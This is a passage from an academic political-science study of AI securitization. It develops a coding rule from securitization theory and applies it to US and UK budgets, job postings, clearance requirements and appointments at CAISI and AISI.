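Léonard's first criterion is partly circular. It identifies security practices by the accepted threats that governments use them against, and Léonard and Kaunert say that accepted threats are issues someone securitized earlier. A researcher can avoid this circularity by listing accepted threats and the usual tools against them from documents that predate the study period and do not concern AI. Without such a list, a researcher could easily conclude that testing AI is security work because a body called the AI Security Institute does it.

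In its original form, the second criterion excludes almost nothing, because most of what governments do about advanced AI is recent. Even a leaflet advising consumers about chatbots would count as out of the ordinary. Comparing AI with other technologies is more informative, but the result depends on which technology is chosen. Pre-release testing by a government body, for example, is unusual for software but routine for medicines, so a researcher has to justify the choice of comparison.

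Tests for biological and cyber misuse are harder to classify. States have treated biological weapons and cyberattacks as security threats for decades, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen meets the first criterion from the start, and no later record could show a change. The result is also ambiguous, because officials may have started to regard AI as a threat, or biosecurity staff may have added AI models to the many things they already monitor. Cyber testing at NIST, which has published computer-security guidance for decades, could meet one of the two original criteria and fail the other. Since Léonard requires only one of them, the work would count as securitizing.

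AI work outside biology and cybersecurity can help separate these possibilities. If a government began to require security clearances for research on how chatbots affect their users, and involved its defence ministry in that research, this would suggest that it was treating AI itself as a security matter. If such arrangements appear only in biological and cyber testing, existing security programmes have more likely expanded to cover a new tool.

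The Frontex studies also barely show what a negative result would look like. All six of the agency's tasks passed Léonard's test. The closest thing to an exception is a 2006 operation that the later study describes as largely technical, in which experts helped Spain identify migrants who had already landed.

### Vuori's objection

Vuori objects to judging securitization by what organizations do afterwards. If a declaration of threat works by altering rights and duties, as a declaration of war does, any alarm, support or new behaviour that follows is a separate effect that the speaker cannot control. Deterrence is different, because no form of words can guarantee that an adversary feels deterred. Vuori concludes that a change in behaviour "cannot be a criterion for the success or failure of securitization".

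On this view, neither a flat budget nor a doubled one would show whether a minister's declaration about AI had succeeded. Vuori also repeats Wæver's warning that a theory of practices and processes ends up describing every interaction between people, and substitutes impersonal causes for politicians who are responsible for what they say.

Léonard's much earlier work on Frontex suggests the reply that a theory of declarations explains little about security work that nobody announces. Vuori's own account also gives researchers a reason to read administrative documents. If a declaration changes who may do what, officials usually have to write down the new permissions and duties, such as in an order, a clearance rule or an appropriation. These documents can show what the declaration changed, though they don't measure whether it persuaded anyone.

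The objection rules out using a count of security-related job postings to test whether a speech worked. The point about responsibility also stands, because a count can show that an institute has changed but not who decided on the change.

### A coding rule for AI risk work

The rule proposed here keeps Léonard's first criterion as "tool used" and the revised second criterion as "partner agency". It adds categories for the threat, the degree of secrecy and the audience, meaning the people who receive the work and can act on it. This definition of audience is narrower than the Copenhagen School's, in which the audience has to accept a claim. A coder answers yes or no for each category, using only what the record states.

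| Category | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| Threat named | Attack, espionage, weapons, or loss of control over an AI system with danger to life on a large scale | Error, bias, poor performance, loss of market share |
| Tool used | A method on the pre-AI list of security tools, such as threat intelligence or export control | Standards, research grants, ordinary product testing, risk assessment |
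| Partner agency | A defence, intelligence or police body with a stated role | A university, company or economic ministry; a security body that only receives a copy |
| Secrecy | Classified work, or vetting beyond what the employer asks of all staff | Commercial confidentiality, protection of personal data |
| Audience | Security officials receive the results in order to act on them | Developers, regulators or the public receive them |

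A record counts as "security" if at least three answers are yes, including at least one for the threat or the tool. The second condition is necessary because the other three categories tend to occur together. A project with an intelligence service will usually be secret and report to security officials, so three yeses could reflect a single fact. The rule will undercount secret work, because a tersely worded contract for such work may mention neither threat nor tool and be classified as "other".

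Two invented job postings illustrate the rule. Both seek a biologist to test whether AI models can help design a pathogen. In the first, the employer requires its standard checks and publishes the results for developers. Only the threat category is marked yes, so the posting counts as "other". The second describes the same tests but requires high-level clearance, names an intelligence service as a partner and sends the results to security officials. Four categories are marked yes, so it counts as "security". The rule can therefore detect a change in biological testing over time, which Léonard's first criterion cannot. It is also stricter than the original criteria. A 2007 Frontex workshop on border drones would probably not count as "security", although surveillance drones would qualify as a tool.

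A researcher cannot tell from a single record whether something is new, so novelty is not a category. To detect a change, the researcher applies the rule to records from before and after a chosen date, and ideally to records of comparable work on another technology. The threshold of three is a judgment, so the researcher should repeat the count with thresholds of two and four. A trend that disappears at either of these thresholds is too fragile to report as a finding.

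### Checking agreement between coders

Two people should code the same records without consulting each other. Suppose they code 100 job postings, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: security | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: security | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Coder A: other | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 84 postings, so observed agreement is 0.84. Some of this would occur even if each coder handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Both would choose "security" in 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.144 of cases and "other" in 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384, which makes chance agreement about 0.53. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

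κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 postings, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.81.

Both coders classify 30% of the postings as security work, and at least one of them does so for 46%. With this much disagreement, a reported rise from 35% to 40% over a year could easily come from a difference in how coders applied the rule.

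Raw agreement can also be high when coders are doing badly. Suppose they again agree on 84 postings, but only two of those are "security", and each coder alone applies that label to eight of the other 16. Each coder then uses the label ten times, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.11. This is likely in a large department where few jobs involve AI security, and reporting only the 84% would hide the low kappa.

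Kappa does not show whether the rule is right, since two coders who both mistake routine vetting for secrecy will agree. The 16 disputed postings are the best place to look for faults in the rule. If most of the disputes are about what counts as a partner, for example, the researcher should rewrite that definition and test it on a new sample, because the coders will already have discussed the first 100.

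## Budget lines and what they show

Budget documents are a good first test of the coding rule because governments publish them every year in a fairly stable form. They also provide two kinds of evidence, the amount that officials want to spend, may spend or have spent, and their stated reasons, which appear in accompanying text called the justification.

The US government asked for more than twice as much money for CAISI, its AI testing centre, for fiscal 2027 as for 2026, and cited specific threats to justify the request. Congress has not yet settled the amount. The public budget also leaves out the intelligence agencies, which may spend far more on the same kind of work.

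### From request to outturn

To follow one unit, a researcher needs three figures for each year. The budget request is what the executive asks for, the appropriation is what the legislature grants, and the outturn is what the organization spends. American budget documents usually give obligations as the closest equivalent to an outturn. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract, and the cash may follow months later.

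*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the stages of NIST's budget process. The agency sends its request to the Commerce Department, which aligns it with the department's priorities and passes it to the White House budget office. The president then sends a budget to Congress. House and Senate committees write separate versions, the two chambers reconcile them, and the president signs the result. When Gates and Szakal presented their slides on 16 June 2026, Congress was still considering the 2027 budget and NIST was already working on the one for 2028.

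Because the stages take so long, the fiscal year is a poor guide to when anyone made a decision. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but NIST published its request in April 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two AI models that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The increase for 2027 therefore cannot be a response to those models, although it might look like one on a graph of yearly totals.

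Appropriations can also arrive late. President Trump signed the one for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), almost four months after the fiscal year began. An agency that gets its money late may spend less than planned even if no one decided to cut its spending.

The figures for all of NIST's AI work, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, show how much the choice of stage matters.

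| NIST's AI programme ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Obligations | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |

NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI appropriation in 2025. In 2026 it planned to commit $14 million more than Congress had granted for the year, presumably using money left over from earlier years. Appropriations rose by 10% between 2025 and 2026, while obligations, the amounts committed, were due to rise by 83%. An analyst who cited only the 83% figure could mistake what was mostly delayed spending for a surge in AI work.

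CAISI's spending is harder to trace than the AI programme's, because NIST's programme tables give obligations only for AI as a whole. A researcher can see what the government requested for the centre and roughly what Congress allowed, but not what the centre spent. IFP lists several ways CAISI's resources could grow without a change to its budget line. NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of the main research account, and other agencies can lend the centre staff or pay it to run tests.

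### CAISI's share of laboratory funding

According to Gates and Szakal, the 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. It would also cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the centre's share of that funding would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%. Most of the increase comes from the centre's own growth, since $28.0 million would be 3.3% of laboratory funding even at the 2026 level. Cuts elsewhere account for the remaining half a percentage point.

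AI was the only programme in the NIST request with an increase above inflation. Several other programmes also have some connection with security, but NIST proposed to cut biotechnology by 35%, quantum science by 32%, and cybersecurity and privacy by 5%, all relative to their inflation-adjusted levels. This pattern looks more like a preference for AI than a general concern with security, which would probably have led NIST to increase cybersecurity funding and not to cut biotechnology so deeply.

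The same NIST document also shows why analysts need to read the number and the text together. NIST wrote that its budget "protects investments in critical, emerging, and digital technologies" and listed quantum science and biotechnology among them. An analyst who coded only the text would record both as protected.

Budget requests are weak evidence of what Congress will fund. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $707.2 million for NIST's research account, and Congress granted $843.9 million for the same work, plus $405.3 million for projects chosen by its members. The administration also asked Congress to end a $175 million programme for small manufacturers. Congress kept it, and the administration proposed ending it again for 2027. Requests are good evidence of what the president's officials want, which is often what a researcher into securitization needs to know. But because the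 $28.0 million is a request, it would be wrong to call it CAISI's budget.

A change in NIST's categories complicates comparisons between years. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $618.0 million for a line called "Laboratory Programs". Gates and Szakal use almost the same name for a larger category, the whole research account apart from members' projects, for which they give a request of $729.2 million. Comparing these two figures would give an 18% increase in requested laboratory funding, but on a consistent definition the request rose by 3%, from $707.2 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, explains that the 2027 request replaced three old categories with seven new ones, and cites a NIST table that converts between them.

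### Why the published figures differ

Articles and official papers from 2026 give at least six different amounts for CAISI. The amounts measure different things, and none is simply an error.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress told NIST to spend through CAISI in 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's own figure for the centre's 2026 base |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan |
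| $20 million | The yearly limit in a House bill that would establish the centre in law |
| $27 million | The 2027 request, in NIST's written justification |
| $28 million | The 2027 request, in NIST's slides |

The first amount comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes it as providing at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to $10,000,000" through CAISI. Congress set a minimum for AI in general but only a maximum for the testing centre, so NIST could have given CAISI much less and still complied. The provision is therefore poor evidence that Congress saw the centre as urgent. It is unclear why NIST's base is $1 million above the maximum.

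The $27 million and $28 million figures differ because Gates and Szakal appear to have credited CAISI with the whole $17.0 million rise in the AI programme. The House Science Committee attributes $16.053 million of that rise to CAISI and the other $0.947 million to adjustments to the programme's base. The lower figure is therefore better, and it makes the centre's share of laboratory funding 3.7% instead of 3.8%.

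IFP's $15 million includes money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. The fund lent CAISI $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half of that in each year. The $15 million is a fair estimate of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but a poor measure of lasting support because the loan runs out and may have to be repaid. Congress may already be concerned about repayment, since a House Science Committee list includes a withdrawn amendment to the CAISI bill that would have authorized "reimbursement of loans".

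IFP reports that the loan predates the centre's renaming in June 2025, and quotes its purpose as including "evaluating AI models to assess their dual-use capabilities", meaning capabilities with both civilian and military uses. So the government was already paying for tests of dangerous capabilities when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and the centre's security work cannot have started with the renaming. That fits the reaction of Brad Carson, who saw the new centre as a continuation of the old one. However, the loan also covers more ordinary work on good practice in risk management and the secure and effective use of AI by federal agencies, and IFP does not say how the money was split.

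NIST's accounts may allow a more precise date. They show that the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, transferred $5.7 million to NIST in fiscal 2024 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 "for IT modernization". The transfers total exactly $10 million, so they are probably the loan, although NIST does not name it. NIST still held all of the first transfer at the end of September 2024, which would explain why IFP assigns the money to later years. If these transfers are the loan, the Biden administration had released more than half of it before the 2024 election.

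### Reading the justification

In its written case for the 2027 increase, NIST first argues that the money would help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", a goal it takes from the administration's AI Action Plan. It then turns to threats, saying that CAISI would test commercial AI systems for "cybersecurity and chemical/biological-related threats", study advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess the state of AI progress worldwide.

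NIST divides the increase into two parts. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, including the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". At most, then, 69% of the new money is for security testing, and some of that would go on measuring ordinary performance. (The $11 million for testing is separate from the centre's existing base, which happens to be the same size. The House Science Committee's paper runs the two together.)

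In the supporting tables, pay and benefits for 34 new posts come to $5.1 million, about a third of the increase. Another $3.0 million would go to research contracts and $1.8 million to equipment. As a measurable result, NIST promised to publish eight rapid evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four. The increase comes to about $4 million for each extra report. Either the reports would be very expensive, or much of the money is for work that the measure does not capture, such as building the tests or briefing other agencies. Agencies also tend to choose measures that are easy to count.

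Under the coding rule, this justification gets a yes for the threat category because it names cyber and chemical or biological threats. It gets a no on the other four criteria, because testing commercial products is not a traditional security method, the text names no defence or intelligence partner and no clearance requirement, and the promised output is for the public. One yes out of five makes the record "other". A coder who regarded the study of Chinese models as threat intelligence could raise the score to two, which would pass only at the lowest of the three thresholds. CAISI's published task list mentions the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so a researcher who coded several documents together might reach a different result. Based on the budget text alone, NIST justified a testing programme partly by citing threats, but did not describe a security programme.

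NIST's description of its AI work seems at first to change sharply from one year to the next. A paragraph in its 2026 submission described the work as measurement, standards and evaluation that would strengthen technological leadership, economic competitiveness and national security. The paragraph did not name the testing centre or any particular threat, both of which NIST named a year later.

Part of the contrast comes from the form of the documents. An agency has to justify each increase it requests in detail, and the 2026 submission has "No increases requested" where the list of increases would normally be. NIST therefore had no need to explain why CAISI needed more money or to list the threats that the money would address. The general description of AI hardly changed between the two years, and both versions have "national security" at the end of the same list of goals. A better comparison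 would use two years in which NIST asked for more money for AI, or a year in which it asked for an increase in some other technology.

### Estimates of what the centre needs

Whether $27 million is a lot depends on what the centre is supposed to do. IFP estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all its tasks would cost at least $84 million.

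IFP grouped the tasks given to the centre by the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's announcement into four areas. It estimated how many people each area would need after talking to members of AI evaluation organizations and looking at staffing in comparable bodies such as Britain's AISI. It then budgeted about $350,000 a year per person, based on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal costs to salaries.

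| Area of work, full version | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and industry contacts | 10.2 |
| Total | 52.0 |

The remaining $32 million covers managers and support staff, a 10% margin for overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP acknowledges that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The computing allowance seems more doubtful, because thorough tests of the most advanced models can use a great deal of computing power. IFP sets it at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million, and doubling it would add as much again to the total.

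These are an advocate's estimates of need, and a different list of tasks would produce different estimates. They still help interpret the request, which is close to the cost of the limited version. IFP says a centre of that size could test new models for weapons-related and cyber risks and look for backdoors in Chinese systems, but would have little capacity to help decide what intelligence agencies should find out about foreign AI. The full version could work closely with the agencies on this. The requested amount is therefore enough for security testing, but probably not for the regular joint work with intelligence agencies that would count most heavily under the coding rule.

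### The 2027 appropriation

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year appropriation for NIST. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. Gates and Szakal give no separate House figure for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five draft bills on 12 November. Meanwhile, the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally continue the previous year's rate of spending, which for CAISI would be about $10 million or $11 million a year.

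A separate bill would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorization permits Congress to appropriate money later but does not provide any. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

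The bill the committee approved would also add "security" to the centre's name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. But the bill would authorize $7 million a year less than the president requested for the centre under its current name. The chairman said he supported a higher figure, and the committee may well raise it.

Security spending on AI might also appear outside CAISI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, which the coding rule lists as a security tool, including those on advanced AI chips. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the bureau $414.2 million, about 15 times the request for CAISI. Much of that will go on technologies other than AI, so the figure cannot simply be added to CAISI's, but a study that followed only the body with "AI" in its name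 would miss the bureau's spending on AI.

### Classified budgets

The largest gap in the open record is spending by the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, has reportedly told lawmakers that it is spending billions of dollars on testing AI models in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the NSA is spending more than 180 times CAISI's $11 million base.

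The comparison is rough because the two amounts may cover different things. Nearly all of CAISI's money is for staff, contracts and equipment at a small centre. A total in the billions could include data centres, secure networks and payments for access to models, most of which the NSA would need even if it only wanted to use AI in its own work. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems is useful both to an agency that fears such attacks and to one that carries them out. Even a confirmed figure would therefore not show how much the government spends on AI as a threat, though it would show that the open budget contains only a small part of official testing.

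Researchers cannot check the amount in the usual way because the US government publishes an overall total for intelligence but keeps the budgets of individual agencies secret. Congress funds these agencies through the same bill as the armed forces. *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, gives the bill's total for 2027 as nearly $1.1 trillion. A few billion dollars is less than half of one percent of that, too little to notice.

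Missing records bias a study of AI securitization as well as making it less precise. Security work is often secret, so the records a researcher cannot see are the ones most likely to show securitization. Collecting more open documents does not correct this bias, because the secret records are still missing.

Spending hidden from open budgets can distort trends more than totals. Suppose a government spends $100 million on AI testing, all in open budgets, including $40 million on security work. The next year it moves $30 million of the security work to an intelligence agency and changes nothing else. The open budget now shows $70 million for testing, of which $10 million is for security. The visible security share has fallen from 40% to 14%, and a researcher might conclude that the government was losing interest in AI as a threat, when it had moved the work to its security professionals. Under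 Léonard and Kaunert's revised criterion, that transfer would itself be evidence of securitization.

An open budget can also rise without any increase in the work, as CAISI's would if it took over tests that the NSA had previously run in secret. A researcher who finds a change in an open budget should therefore check whether a task moved between agencies in the same period. Totals from open budgets are best treated as a minimum for security spending, and they give little indication of security's share of everything the government does.

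### AISI and the British package

In Britain, a spending review sets each department's limits for several years. Every year the government asks Parliament for money in the Main Estimate, revises the request in a Supplementary Estimate, and reports actual spending, called the outturn, in the department's annual report and accounts. Parliament almost never changes an Estimate, so the request and the grant are usually the same. The useful comparison is therefore between plans and outturn, whereas in the United States it is often between the request and the appropriation.

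AISI does not publish accounts separate from DSIT's. Its outturn is visible only where the department reports it separately, and researchers have to check that the figures cover the same teams each year. Funding announcements are a poor substitute. For example, the £100 million that the government announced in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became AISI was start-up funding rather than a yearly budget.

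IFP offers an indirect guide to AISI's budget. It describes its $84 million estimate for CAISI as on a par with comparable organizations, and it names AISI most often among them. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain devotes to AISI. These figures are hard to reconcile. If AISI costs about $84 million, the $850 million figure would be right only if the American government's budget were ten times Britain's. Federal spending is only about four times total British public spending, which would make the equivalent closer to $340 million. IFP may have compared the whole American budget with a narrower British total, such as departmental budgets, which leave out most welfare payments and debt interest. Either way, Britain spends a much larger share of its budget on AI testing than the United States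 does openly, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

In October 2026 the Treasury announced a new package in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, including £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. Neither amount is a yearly budget. The £120 million would come to £40 million a year over three years, or £30 million a year over four. The next Estimates should help to settle whether it comes on top of AISI's existing allocation or includes it.

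The biosecurity laboratory may be the more revealing item, because the Treasury announced it as part of a plan for AI. This suggests that ministers connect biosecurity with AI, which the laboratory alone would not show. Under the coding rule, the laboratory would count as "security" if it tested AI models with defence scientists and reported to security officials, but probably not if it developed vaccines and published its results.

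How a coder classifies the laboratory can change the result considerably. AISI receives 55% of the £220 million for the two items. A coder might count both, one or neither as security spending, and so report anything from zero to £220 million. The share also falls as the definition of AI spending widens. If government spending on AI, including computing and skills, totals £1 billion, £220 million is 22% of it, and if the total is £2 billion, the share is 11%.

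### Choosing a denominator

The American figures show the same problem with real totals. The table uses $11 million for CAISI in 2026 and the $27 million requested for 2027. For illustration, it treats all of the centre's work as security work.

| CAISI as a share of | 2026 | 2027 request | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI programme | 19.6% | 37.0% | 1.9 times |
| NIST's critical and emerging technology programme | 5.4% | 15.6% | 2.9 times |
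| NIST's laboratory funding | 1.3% | 3.7% | 2.8 times |
| All of NIST | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 times |

All four rows are correct, but an author could use them to support quite different conclusions. The last is the most misleading because NIST's total for 2026 includes $663.2 million for projects, many of them buildings, that members of Congress had chosen, and the request leaves such projects out. Without them, CAISI's share in 2026 was 0.9%, and the increase falls from 5.3 times to 3.4 times. Part of the remaining increase comes from the proposed closure of the manufacturing programme, which is unrelated to AI and which Congress has already refused once.

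The amount that counts as security spending is also uncertain. In the 2027 request, it is $11 million, or 15% of the AI programme, if only the new testing money counts, and 37% if everything the centre does counts.

The AI programme is usually the best denominator for a study of securitization, because the question is whether security is displacing other AI work, such as standards for accuracy or reliability. It is not doing so in absolute terms, since funding for NIST's AI programme outside CAISI would rise from $45 million in 2026 to $46 million in 2027. Laboratory funding is the better denominator for asking whether NIST as a whole is giving AI testing priority over its traditional measurement work. The answer there is clearer, because the request would cut $52.9 million from basic measurement research while adding $16 million for CAISI.

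## Job postings, headcounts and appointments

NIST's 2027 budget request includes pay for 34 new posts at its testing centre, but a budget table does not show what the new staff would do or whether anyone would take the jobs. Staffing records can help with both. A job posting shows the skills an organization wanted on a particular date, the team it was hiring for and often the security clearance it required. A headcount shows how many people the organization had after hires and departures. Appointment records name individuals, so a researcher can trace where leaders worked before and after holding a post.

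Job postings, headcounts and appointments often point to different conclusions. An institute can advertise ten security jobs and fill two, or borrow a dozen intelligence officers without advertising anything. For the American centre, the postings are the most informative source, because two from 2026 require top-secret clearance. AISI's postings mostly show continuity. The arrival of a director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is weaker evidence of change at AISI than the press coverage suggested.

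### Building a dated set of postings

American federal agencies advertise jobs on USAJOBS, and British departments use Civil Service Jobs. A researcher should search both sites, the institutes' own careers pages and archived copies of all of them, using every name each institute has had, because old names can stay in use long after a change. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people hired by the "AI Safety Institute" in entries that all date from after the institute changed its name, so a search for "Security Institute" would find none of them.

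Most postings are open only briefly. NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) was open from 13 to 20 November 2024, and NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) closed earlier that month after a week. Anyone who checked once a month could easily have missed both. USAJOBS offers data on closed postings, and commercial job boards copy many postings along with their dates.

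Job boards' copies of postings can contain mistakes. One board's copy of NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* lists a US Navy command as the employer, although all the duties are at CAISI. A coder who relied on that copy would wrongly record a military partner.

Trade reports can mislead researchers about dates. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that the centre was looking for AI experts. NIST had published the call, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, on 19 December 2025, five weeks before the president signed the 2026 appropriation. A researcher who dated the call to March might conclude that the new money had prompted it.

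For each posting, the researcher records the vacancy number, the opening and closing dates, the team, the duties, and the rules on clearance and citizenship. The vacancy number helps to remove duplicates. It also helps to delete stock wording before coding. NIST referred to a "severe shortage of candidates" in both 2024 and 2026. This is the standard wording for direct-hire authority, a power to recruit without ranking the applicants, although it sounds like a response to an emergency. The IT specialist in 2024 could work from anywhere in the country, while the centre now expects staff to come in. President Trump ordered federal employees in general back to their offices in January 2025, so this change is not necessarily a sign of tighter security.

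### Recruits who never answered a posting

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for a faster route, because leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting "class approval", which lets the institute hire a limited number of people for certain kinds of role without open competition or case-by-case permission. These roles may never appear on Civil Service Jobs. DSIT's *Response* to a question about appointments since July 2024 states that many of the department's recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

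Departments use the exception to recruitment on merit when skills are scarce or needed only briefly, whether or not the work concerns security. The register lists 33 senior appointments between April and October 2025. Fifteen were at AISI, but 12 were lawyers on loan to the competition authority, and one was an adviser on school improvement. Other examples in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* include census statisticians and staff for Covid-19 testing. DSIT's case for setting aside the ordinary rules, which the Commission summarizes as meeting an "urgent strategic goal", resembles what the Copenhagen School describes, but it may reflect these ordinary staffing needs instead.

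The register is still useful because it gives job titles. The 15 AISI recruits include heads of testing and alignment, two specialists in AI's effects on society, and a chief information security officer. No title refers to weapons or cyberattacks. However, the Commission leaves out anyone whose name a department has withheld for confidentiality, which may well include recruits from intelligence. The register also covers only people with director-level rank or pay. Appointments that the Commission approved individually are in separate monthly lists, such as the Civil Service Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025).

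The American centre also has staff who never applied through USAJOBS. In its call for experts, NIST offered guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. Universities employ other researchers to support NIST's AI evaluations, through a programme described in the posting *Assistant Research Scientist*. Neither institute has to advertise publicly to borrow an official from an intelligence agency. Job postings therefore probably understate the number of security specialists, and they would not show an increase in borrowing by either institute.

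### Clearance requirements at the American centre

NIST's recent postings for the centre refer to national security far more consistently than they demand clearance.

| Posting | Main work | Clearance required |
|---|---|---|
| IT specialist, November 2024 | Testing models and their safeguards; "AI safety problems" | None stated |
| Applied Systems scientist, December 2025 | Measuring AI in real-world use | None stated |
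| Frontier Assessment staff, 2026 | Comparing American and foreign AI; tracking threats | None stated |
| Biological AI specialist, 2026 | Testing AI models built for biology | None stated |
| Cyber specialist, 2026 | Assessing AI's offensive cyber capabilities | Top secret |
| Chemical-biological lead, 2026 | Testing language models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities | Top secret |

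The 2024 posting does not mention national security or require a clearance. All five later postings mention national security, even NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* for the Applied Systems job, which is mainly about whether AI works reliably in practice, but only two require a clearance. A researcher would therefore find a larger increase by counting mentions than by counting clearance requirements, but the requirements are better evidence of practice because they determine who can do the job. The numbers are very small, and the 2024 posting was for a generalist. Without a cyber or biological posting from that year, it is impossible to tell whether the clearance requirement is new.

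Under the coding rule, the cyber post counts as security work. NIST required clearance and asked for someone to work with the "national security community", assess cyber threats and brief security officials. Two careful coders could disagree about the chemical-biological lead. It clearly gets a yes for the threat and the clearance, but the third yes depends on whether "interagency partners" and "national security stakeholders" count as defence or intelligence bodies with a stated role. The Frontier Assessment job gets a yes only for the threat, so it counts as "other".

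The postings give two reasons to doubt that NIST requires clearance simply to protect the secrets of the companies whose models it tests. First, NIST says both jobs that require clearance involve "immediate access to classified intelligence". Second, the Frontier Assessment team works with AI companies on tests before release, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. NIST did not ask that team's recruits for clearance, so access to unreleased models is evidently not enough to require clearance.

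The two biology jobs cover closely related subjects, but their stated clearance requirements differ. NIST required clearance for the lead, who would coordinate with other agencies. It stated no such requirement for the specialist in biological AI models, who would write software, run tests and analyse what the results mean for biosecurity. The difference seems to depend much more on whether someone needs to read intelligence than on how dangerous the subject is.

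Applicants for the two cleared jobs had to hold the clearance already. Vetting at this level can take many months, so NIST may only have wanted to save time. But the rule also limits applicants largely to people who have worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. Over several rounds of hiring, that could change the character of a small centre.

Both clearance requirements are for cyber or chemical-biological work, so existing security programmes may have expanded to cover a new tool. A clearance requirement in the Frontier Assessment posting, which covers the overall progress of American and foreign AI, would have been stronger evidence that the government regarded AI itself as the threat. Other recruitment in 2026 was closer to NIST's traditional work. The Agent Security posting, which NIST opened in February, concerned vulnerabilities in AI systems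 and guidance on avoiding them. The Partnerships team was hiring a computer scientist to write technical guidelines, and its posting mentions evaluation methods and security frameworks.

Counting teams can suggest a trend where there is none. In the December 2025 call, NIST described six kinds of work and mentioned national security in two. By September 2026, its careers page listed six teams, three with national security duties. The share rose from a third to a half only because NIST had separated cyber from chemistry and biology and combined two kinds of measurement work into one team.

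### AISI before and after its change of name

Ian Hogarth said AISI had focused on security from the start, while Michael Birtwistle saw a pivot in 2025. Old job postings offer a partial check on this disagreement. In January 2024, more than a year before its name changed, AISI was recruiting someone to build a team on extreme harms from loss of control, including AI systems that copy or improve themselves. Electronic Specifier's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* reproduces this posting and one for a safeguards lead, who would study how well the protections in AI models withstand "a range of threats". WiredGov also lists a posting for a chief information security officer.

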